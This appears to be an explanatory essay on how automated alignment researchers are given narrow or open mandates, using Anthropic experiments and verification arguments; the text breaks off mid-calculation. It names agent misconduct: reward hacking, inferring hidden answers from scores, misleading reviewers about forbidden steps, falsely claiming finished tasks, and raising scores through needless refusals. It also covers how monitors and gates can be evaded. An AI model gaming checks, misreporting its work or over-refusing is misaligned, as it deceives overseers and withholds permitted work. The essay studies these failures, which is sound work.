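# Narrow tasks and open mandates for automated alignment researchers

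## What a research mandate fixes and what it leaves open

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent, or a team of them, that does part of this work by proposing ideas, running experiments and reporting the results. Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, described the team's plan in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). The team would train a roughly human-level alignment researcher, give it as many of the team's own tasks as possible, and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

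Laboratories want automated alignment researchers because they are short of people and may be short of time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), an Anthropic project, write that they have far more exciting directions than researchers. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), worries more about speed. If AI labour accelerates capabilities development while safety work still waits on slow and scarce humans, he argues, the humans will probably run out of time. Leike, by then at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, because that model can then take on the work of aligning a superintelligence. He reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, has already taken over some of the research, and that over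 the course of 2025 it came to write almost all research code and do most of the reading of transcripts.

### The parts of a mandate

Someone still has to tell the agent what to do. A mandate is what a researcher has to do and may decide, and it has four parts:

- The question: what the work should find out or bring about.
- The measure of success: the test, score or judge that settles whether the work went well.
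- The method and workflow: which techniques to try, in what order, with how many agents and with what division of labour.
- The decision to stop: a spent budget, a score above some threshold, or the researcher's own view that more work would be pointless.

People can fix some parts of a research mandate and leave the others open. A clinical trial protocol fixes nearly all of them before the first patient enrols, while a tenured professor may work with none of them fixed. Fixing the measure also fixes most of the question, because a researcher who answers only for a score will treat the score as the question. The right to stop is easy to overlook. A researcher without it will keep improving a number after it no longer means much, while one who can stop freely can quit on a lucky result.

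A narrow task is a mandate that fixes the question and the measure of success, leaving at most the method open. An open mandate lets the researcher choose or change the question and the measure.

### One problem at five widths

Suppose a laboratory has a chat model that tends to agree with users who are wrong, a fault called sycophancy. The laboratory also has a test of 1,000 questions with known answers, each of which begins with the user confidently stating a wrong one. The score is the percentage of questions the model still answers correctly. Here are five mandates the laboratory could write for this problem.

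| Mandate | Question | Measure | Method | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run this experiment | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Raise this score by this method | fixed | fixed | technique fixed, details open | open within a budget |
| Raise this score by any method | fixed | fixed | open | open within a budget |
| Find out why the model does this and how to measure it | topic fixed, question open | open | open | open |
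| Decide what most needs study | open | open | open | open |

An agent told to "run this experiment" trains the model further on 5,000 supplied dialogues in which an assistant corrects its user, with supplied settings, and reports the score before and after. Even with this much specified, the agent has to decide what to do with dialogues that break off halfway, whether "you may be right, but most textbooks give a different date" counts as giving in, and which plots to show. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues more generally that agents' apparently well-defined tasks contain many judgement calls. In its example, automated red teaming, an agent searches for situations in which a model misbehaves, and has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to read a given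 transcript and how to present the results.

The mandate "Raise this score by this method" still fixes the technique, which is further training on corrective dialogues. But the agent now writes or selects the dialogues, decides how many to use and how long to train, and stops when the score stops improving.

If the mandate is *raise this score by any method*, the agent may also change the reward signal used in training, add an instruction that the model reads before every conversation, or intervene on the model's internal activations. Real projects have had mandates about this broad. Anthropic, for instance, had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, including sycophancy. But under this mandate the agent cannot change the test. Suppose it notices that its best method produces a model that contradicts everybody, including users who are right. The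 score still goes up, because none of the 1,000 questions includes a user who is right. The agent can mention this in its write-up, but the mandate doesn't authorize it to replace the test with a better one and work on that instead.

A research mandate might ask an agent to find out why a model is sycophantic and how to measure it. Human raters may have preferred agreeable answers during training. The model may treat a confident claim as evidence, which is sensible if the user is a specialist. Or it may know the right answer and give way out of something like politeness. These explanations need different tests, and if the model is treating claims as evidence, some of the agreement is not a fault. The agent could find that "sycophancy" is two problems and that the laboratory's score mixes them. Someone would then have to judge the explanation and the proposed test without a score to go by.

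An agent asked to decide what most needs study might return to studying sycophancy, or it might recommend switching to another question, say, whether models are lenient when they review other models' research. It produces a proposal or a ranking of proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton count assessing research proposals among the hard-to-verify parts of safety research and point out that a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time and resources.

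The biggest step in this series is from raising the score by any method to finding out why the model behaves as it does. If a mandate gives the agent a score it may not replace, the task is narrow, even if the agent is free to choose its methods and can be extremely inventive with them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect laboratories to move roughly along this line. In the early stage of automation they sketch, humans set the targets and high-level directions, while agents optimise against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models. In the later stage, agents devise new metrics and research paradigms, and propose directions within them. Humans then evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

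### Openness of the question is separate from permissions

A research mandate sets how broad a question an agent works on, while permissions set which files and networks it can access and how much computing budget it can use. Permissions can be tight or loose whether the question is narrow or broad, so an open mandate does not imply an unrestricted agent.

An agent can have a very open mandate, such as deciding what most needs study, and still be able to do almost no direct damage. This is the case if it can read only a folder of transcripts and an archive of papers, has no network access or computing budget for experiments, and can produce only a ten-page memo. Any harm would then come from people acting on a bad memo.

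Now take the mandate to raise the sycophancy score by further training, and give it to an agent with administrator rights on the laboratory's computing cluster, an internet connection and write access to the scoring script. The question is about as narrow as questions get. But the agent could delete other teams' data, send model weights outside the company, or edit the script so that the score rises by itself. (Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises a score by a route that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure.)

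A laboratory can set the breadth of an agent's mandate separately from its permissions, and the two need different safeguards. Sandboxes and access controls limit the damage from loose permissions, but they don't protect against a misleading memo. The two are somewhat connected in practice, since an agent that has to find out why a model gives in to its users will probably need to run experiments, but it doesn't necessarily need internet access.

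### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a laboratory is willing to leave open depends largely on whether it can tell good work from bad. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a 2024 post, and Bowkis and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing a conclusion about what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. Identifying objects in images is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact rules for what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people judge it without trouble.

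The troublesome cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval does not show that work on such a task is correct, and adding reviewers does not help if they share the flaw. The paper counts steering a body of research as one of these tasks, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A mandate to decide what most needs study involves roughly the same judgements.

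Alignment is fuzzier than most AI research, on their account, because researchers cannot directly observe some of what they need to know. To make a model better at mathematics, they can train it, test it on mathematics problems, adjust the training and repeat. But they cannot simply deploy a powerful model to find out whether it would take a harmful action. They have to use stand-ins, such as behavioural tests, signals from inside the network or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the powerful model would do once deployed.

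Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and concedes that his team has made little progress on such tasks. He doesn't think this blocks the project. Researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They have a score for how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, and automated audits for how well production models behave. In other areas, he suggests, they could write a rubric (a list of explicit grading criteria), let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions of taste.

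This is a reasonable reply, but it mostly shifts the fuzzy work to the people who define the task. When they turn "make the model less sycophantic" into 1,000 questions and a percentage, they have already judged which behaviour matters and what would count as less of it. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since choosing the test may take an afternoon and then shape months of agents' work.

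### Three ways of evaluating research

Two labels are rather few for this range of work. Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by how people can evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear, quantitative metric improved. The standard example is how well a language model predicts internet text. Much capabilities research works this way, and researchers can set up some alignment research this way too. Carlsmith's examples include lowering rates of sycophancy.

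Carlsmith uses "normal science" for fields such as biology and physics, in which evaluators ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of answering them and reaching consensus. Carlsmith credits this record to constant contact with experiments that can prove an idea wrong, and to formal methods like those of mathematics. Progress is harder to judge in fields with less of either, such as economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and thinks it is well equipped compared with other sciences because researchers can experiment on a model's behaviour and internals at the speed of a computer.

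"Conceptual research" has neither support. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no later result settles the question, or at least not before they have to act. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples. In alignment, Carlsmith includes clarifying threat models, trying to formalise concepts such as agency, and making the overall argument that a given system is safe. Humans' record in this kind of research seems weak to him, with wide and persistent disagreement, but he grants that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the conclusions.

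The categories concern only how work is evaluated, and a piece of work can change category. For example, claims about deceptive AI systems could once be assessed only by argument, but they became partly testable as models improved.

For the laboratory, raising the sycophancy score is number-go-up work, while finding out why the model gives in is mostly normal science. If politeness is the cause, then telling the model that the user prefers blunt correction should remove much of the agreement, which anyone can test. An open mandate can therefore still yield results that people know how to check, though less mechanically than a score. Deciding what most needs study is closer to conceptual work, because the laboratory must commit its budget before it learns whether the choice was right.

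Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment work that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. He guesses that safe superintelligence will require more of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major untestable conceptual advances.

### Frames and reframing

All of this leaves out where questions come from. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most scientists spend most of their time doing "normal science". They work within a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements that shows them what good problems and solutions look like. Kuhn compared this work to solving a jigsaw or a crossword, where the solver knows that a solution exists and there are rules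 about what counts as one. A paradigm similarly lets scientists pick problems they can assume are solvable. A problem can be important without being a puzzle in this sense. Kuhn's examples were a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, which may have no solution. Because scientists assume their puzzles are solvable, failure to solve one ordinarily counts against the scientist rather than the paradigm. Kuhn thought normal science was useful because scientists who aren't constantly arguing about foundations can study problems in detail they would never otherwise reach.

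A frame, at any scale down to a single task, is the set of assumptions about what the problem is, which quantities matter and what would count as a solution. In-frame work improves an answer without changing those assumptions. Reframing replaces the question, the measure or the assumptions behind them with better ones. The frame of the sycophancy test includes the assumptions that agreeing with a mistaken user is one kind of behaviour, that it is always a fault, and that questions with known answers represent the cases people care about. Raising the score from 60 to 90 per cent is in-frame work, while showing that the score mixes two behaviours and building a separate test for each is reframing.

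Bowkis and colleagues use a larger example, from physics, to illustrate how unreliable scientific judgement can be. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium, the luminiferous aether, so it made sense to ask how fast the Earth moves through it. Michelson and Morley built a very sensitive instrument to find out, but their 1887 experiments found no sign of the expected motion. Einstein's special relativity made the question unnecessary in 1905 rather than answering it.

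Kuhn and Carlsmith also use different terms for relativity. Kuhn calls it a scientific revolution, the opposite of normal science. Carlsmith calls it a giant conceptual breakthrough but excludes it from "conceptual research" because physicists could evaluate it by its predictions and mathematics. Kuhn's distinction is about whether work stays inside a frame, while Carlsmith's is about how people check it. From here on, "in-frame work" means what Kuhn calls normal science. The example matters for automated researchers because it shows that a reframing can be checkable once somebody has proposed it. But a mandate that rewarded only better values for the Earth's speed through the aether would still not have called for relativity.

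A narrow task closely resembles one of Kuhn's puzzles, except that a person has set it on purpose. The person who writes it assumes that the score can rise and that a higher score is worth having. If the agent fails, people naturally conclude that it was not good enough.

Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), asks how much research that looks good on measurable goals advances goals that are hard to measure. A laboratory's choice of mandate depends on the answer. If the laboratory fixes the question and the measure, its staff can check the agent's work against a test they chose and need to trust the agent very little, but the agent can't do much if it discovers that the test is bad. If the laboratory leaves both open, the agent may find a better question than the one the staff had in mind, but they will have to recognise without a score that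 it is better.

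## How a checkable research task is built and scored

Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 show how to turn a research problem into a task with a score. In April, Wen and colleagues asked a team of Claude agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described agents that tried to train ten common faults out of language models. Both teams told their agents to raise a given score and let them use almost any method.

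### Measuring how well a weak teacher does

The problem that the April agents worked on comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so a small model takes the place of the person and teaches a larger model, which takes the place of the superhuman system. The larger model might learn to copy the small one, including its mistakes. But it may already have much of the relevant knowledge, which even flawed teaching could bring out.

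The experimenter trains three models. A small model learns from correct answers and becomes the weak teacher. The teacher then labels fresh examples, getting some of them wrong, and a large model (the student) learns from those labels. A second copy of the large model learns from the correct answers, which shows how well the student could have done with perfect teaching. Burns and colleagues call this the ceiling, and they score the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

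PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student with a PGR of 0.23 has recovered 4.6 of those points and gets 64.6% right. With a PGR of 0.97, it has recovered 19.4 points and gets 79.4% right.

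PGR only works as a measure if the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is fairly wide. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a gain of one percentage point through luck would raise the PGR by 0.5. Wen and colleagues therefore chose two open Qwen models that were far apart in ability, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. They also wanted a teacher that did better than chance and training runs that took less than two hours.

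PGR is still a proxy, and a method that scores high on it may not help people supervise a superhuman system at all. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models had already read a great deal of text written by competent humans, which may make good performance unusually easy to bring out. They also expect future systems to be better at imitating people than today's large models are at imitating small ones, so copying the teacher's errors could become a worse problem.

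### The April result and its human baseline

The agents' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Burns and colleagues had found preference data particularly hard. Without any special technique, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the performance gap on ordinary language tasks, but results on preference data were much poorer.

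Two researchers on the April study spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost roughly $18,000. Each agent had its own sandbox, some helper code, the study's implementations of the earlier methods and a vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct answers, so they sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

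Some of the methods are easy to follow. In one, the student learned first from the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then from the whole set in smaller steps, for a PGR of 0.68. In another, the agent kept only the examples whose labels fitted the student's internal grouping of similar texts, for a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and that understanding and verifying a solution took the researchers far less time than proposing one would have.

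The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, but the comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the authors' work. The agents also put in far more hours. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they chose between methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data that researchers consult while still making choices. Some of the 0.97 probably comes from picking methods that happened to suit those particular examples.

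### Reward hacking and failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without improving supervision. Some exploited regularities in how the researchers had built the datasets. Others kept the luckiest of many training runs and built on it, or worked out hidden answers from small changes in the score. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

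Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not score well just by guessing that hard problems have wrong solutions. They had also set aside test questions from different or harder sources than the training data, a standard way to check whether a method has learned something general. On maths and code, this test did not expose the shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the new questions, because a test set from another source can share those patterns.

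The researchers conclude that people should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They did this with two methods found on the chat data, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

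Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this under a headline about results that "vanished in production", which is stronger than the test supports. Wen and colleagues report that the method they tried had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, while another reached 0.97, although Anthropic describes the one they tried as the most effective. They also tried only one simple way of getting the model to express its preferences. The 0.97 method might therefore work on a production model, but nobody has shown that it does.

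### Ten failures and a stricter score

In the August study, Chen and colleagues assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time. Most failures already had several public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the score stopped rising. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, write up a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and post the score for the other agents. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

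| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
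| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The percentages combine several benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

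closed fraction = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

A model that scores 0.5 before training and 0.7 after it has closed 0.4 of the gap. The formula resembles PGR but uses a different ceiling. In April the ceiling was a score that the same large model had reached with correct answers. In August it was a perfect score, and nobody knew whether a small model could reach it, so closing 40% of the hallucination gap could be a mediocre result or close to the best possible.

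The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.05 on the third. The arithmetic mean is 0.55, but the geometric mean is only about 0.32. Improving the weak result from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the geometric mean to 0.40, while improving one of the strong results from 0.80 to 0.85 barely changes it. Both improvements would raise the arithmetic mean by the same small amount, so an agent scored on it could ignore the hard benchmark and keep improving on the easy ones. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point gets a geometric mean of zero.

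The low figure for sycophancy comes partly from this rule. The winning method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than a tenth on the remaining one.

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to improve. A team working on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on its benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. On jailbreaks, three teams each raised the score on their own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks they had not been developed on. Agents could also raise some of these scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

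### What a method had to pass

In April, some agents worked out hidden answers from the score. The agents in August could not do this because they submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate program ran the tests and returned only summary results. There were four further checks.

A held-out test is one that the researcher neither sees nor optimises for. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept back a benchmark that tested the same failure in new material, and stored it under a user account that the agents' processes could not read. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tested an agent using tools instead of plain text. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

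A method can pass this check and still fail on other benchmarks. The prompt injection method closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark but failed on two unseen ones. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were not an independent test of the methods they chose. For that they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every type of failure and conversation length, both in the original models and in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

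The Petri results also give some idea of how far the score can be trusted. On deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4. The winning method got 5.7, which is no detectable improvement on the middle method given the margin of error. On prompt injection, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, at 2.1 against 2.5. The researchers suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that small models may have little room left to improve. They audited only four methods for each failure, so this evidence is tentative.

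The capability gate was meant to reject methods that made a model safer but worse at other tasks. Each trained model was given three short tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for any of its scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. The mathematics and instruction tests had only 200 questions each, so a model that gets 70% right has an interval of roughly six points on either side. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two can overlap even after a substantial drop. Chen and colleagues estimate that the gate misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

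The gate let through losses that look real. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. The paper says that the gate rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. A version under a new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability. Halving the smallest drop the gate can detect would take about four times as many questions, and the evaluator has to run them again for every method.

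A gate can catch many bad submissions when its designers have correctly guessed which shortcut the submissions will take. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm together and rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved this rule. The highest-scoring submission reached 48% on a combined measure of the gap closed but failed the rule, and the best submission that passed every gate reached 22%.

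The code monitor, itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied behaviour from the agent or another frontier model, or used a larger model to generate training data. Without the ban on copying, an agent could have had the small model imitate Claude, and the score would have shown little about how to align a model that has no better model to learn from. Approval covered only the exact code the monitor had read, so an agent that edited its program had to apply again.

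Before training began, the agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, including the reasoning, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system then froze the text and later published it next to the score, so the agent could not invent an explanation afterwards for a method that happened to work. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected it if they differed in any important way. This resembles preregistration in medicine and psychology, where researchers file their plans before collecting data. Still, it does not correct for the luck in reporting the best of about 150 attempts.

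After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read every agent's record, including its written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some cases involved more than one of these). One flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

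### Human ideas without a second try

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored the results. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero.

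The human researchers never saw a score, so they could not fix their ideas. An agent that fell just short of the capability gate could adjust its settings and try again, but a human idea that fell just short failed. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between humans and agents. They also note that choosing the highest of about 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

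The size of the agents' advantage depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the 20% is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Those two methods were also much alike, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as the target. The experiment is good evidence that many rounds of testing beat a single untested proposal, but it can't show how the same researchers would have done with a week and a leaderboard.

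### Training a stronger model

In the main August runs, a frontier model trained much smaller ones. But to align their successors, automated researchers will have to improve models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of capabilities.

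This mandate was narrower in that Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, increased needless refusals or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had undergone full alignment training.

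The 65% is harder to interpret than the main August results. The score came from Petri, and this time the agent was trying to improve that same score, so it was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's production training also has to deal with many problems outside the ten. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but fixing ten measured faults should take far less data than making a model behave well in general. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

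### What people decided before the agents began

People made most of the decisions about what counted as success before the agents started work. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem for April that was unusually well suited to automation, because it had a single objective measure. The researchers chose the pair of models, the datasets, the formula and the methods that would represent human performance. The agents chose the techniques, the experiments and their workflow.

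In August, people selected ten failures that were already widely studied and defined each as a specific behaviour. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark to check that its answers were correct and that it provoked the failure. They accepted a benchmark only if it differed from the others in the set and ran within about half an hour. For each failure, they looked for models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark and chose the one with the most room to improve. The agents therefore worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure, in models that could still improve.

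Each agent received a briefing with a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks, the model's current scores and hints about what would raise them. Agents working on hallucination, for instance, were told that the model should assert only what its source supports while staying useful, and that refusing or hedging would not help the score. Someone had to anticipate those shortcuts. Wen and colleagues expect this sort of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents propose and test more of the ideas.

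## Why narrow tasks need less trust, and where they still fail

All this preparation lets people use an agent's result without trusting the agent. Suppose an agent reports a training method that raises the sycophancy score from 60% to 90%. The laboratory's staff can train a fresh copy of the model by the same method, run the test themselves, and run another test the agent never saw. If the improvement holds up, it hardly matters whether the agent understood why its method works.

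Now suppose the agent had the broader mandate to find out why the model gives in to users. It hands in a 20-page report concluding that sycophancy is two separate problems and that only one of them is serious. The staff can rerun every experiment in the report. But they also depend on the agent's decisions about which experiments to run, which to leave out, and which transcripts to count as harmless agreement. To check those decisions, they would have to redo much of the research.

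Mistakes on a narrow task also tend to do less damage. A bad method fails the test and wastes a few days of computing, while a bad explanation can misdirect the next year's research. A scheming agent, one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, would have more room to scheme on fuzzy work than on work with a clear test. But a laboratory has reason to prefer narrow tasks even if its agents aren't scheming.

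### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden objective could still lead a laboratory into disaster. In the programme they consider, today's agents help find out whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that if a laboratory gives each of 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

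Bowkis and colleagues worry that a laboratory running such a programme could wrongly believe it has aligned the next agent, because its evidence contains errors that neither people nor agents have noticed. They set aside the cases where the first agents sabotage the research or nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the latter case, the laboratory at least knows that it has no solution.

These errors can enter wherever people have to judge how well a stand-in, such as 10,000 honest test conversations, predicts what a powerful model would do once deployed. If the experts all make the same mistake, agents trained on their approval will learn it, and reviewers who share it will approve the agents' work.

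People also make such errors, so the argument also needs reasons to think that agents' errors are harder to spot. One reason is that training removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model's draft papers contain 100 arithmetic slips and 100 unjustified generalisations, and reviewers catch 90 of the slips but only ten of the generalisations. If training removes the errors they caught, the next batch contains ten slips and 90 generalisations. At the same rates, reviewers catch nine of each, so the share of errors they find falls from 50% to 18%.

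In the same invented figures, undetected errors fell from 100 to 82, so the papers got better even though the reviewers' approval became a weaker sign that a paper was sound. The research would get worse only if something else also happened, such as agents learning to make their errors more convincing, which Bowkis and colleagues think is possible.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who is used to human work might not think to check the file name. Agents can also write more papers than people have time to read closely, and reviewers in a hurry miss more. Some future arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow. Once agents design the metrics as well as optimising for them, a flaw in one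 metric will affect every later study that uses it.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models cut corners on hard tasks, but they only cover cases that people noticed. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They give reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research, but no measured comparison.

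In most fields, later work corrects some of what reviewers miss. Physicists gave up the aether because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists have had more trouble correcting errors because their hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because a lab with an overly optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with capabilities research, where a company can try again if a bad plan makes a training run fail. It might not be able to try again if its safety case has a critical flaw.

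Carlsmith also sees some reason for optimism. Companies want agents to design products, plan business strategies and search for cancer cures, and much of that work is fuzzy too, so he expects them to spend a lot on learning to evaluate it. Some of the methods should carry over to alignment. But he warns that they could come too late, because companies may automate capabilities research first and turn to the other sciences only when their models are far more powerful.

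A narrow task removes some of these problems. A held-out test that covers the right cases can expose an unjustified generalisation even if every reviewer missed it. But people still have to judge whether the test measures what they care about, and they have to combine its result with many others.

### Ten studies that share a premise

Researchers can reach a badly wrong conclusion by combining studies that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. The papers look convincing together, but they may all depend on the same theory of why agents behave as they do.

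Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that a model is safe. Each of ten studies then produces a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe, so all ten raise them from 1:1 to 1,024:1. The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one premise, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results carry no information and the odds are still even. Suppose also that the results don't change the 10%. The chance that the model is unsafe is then:

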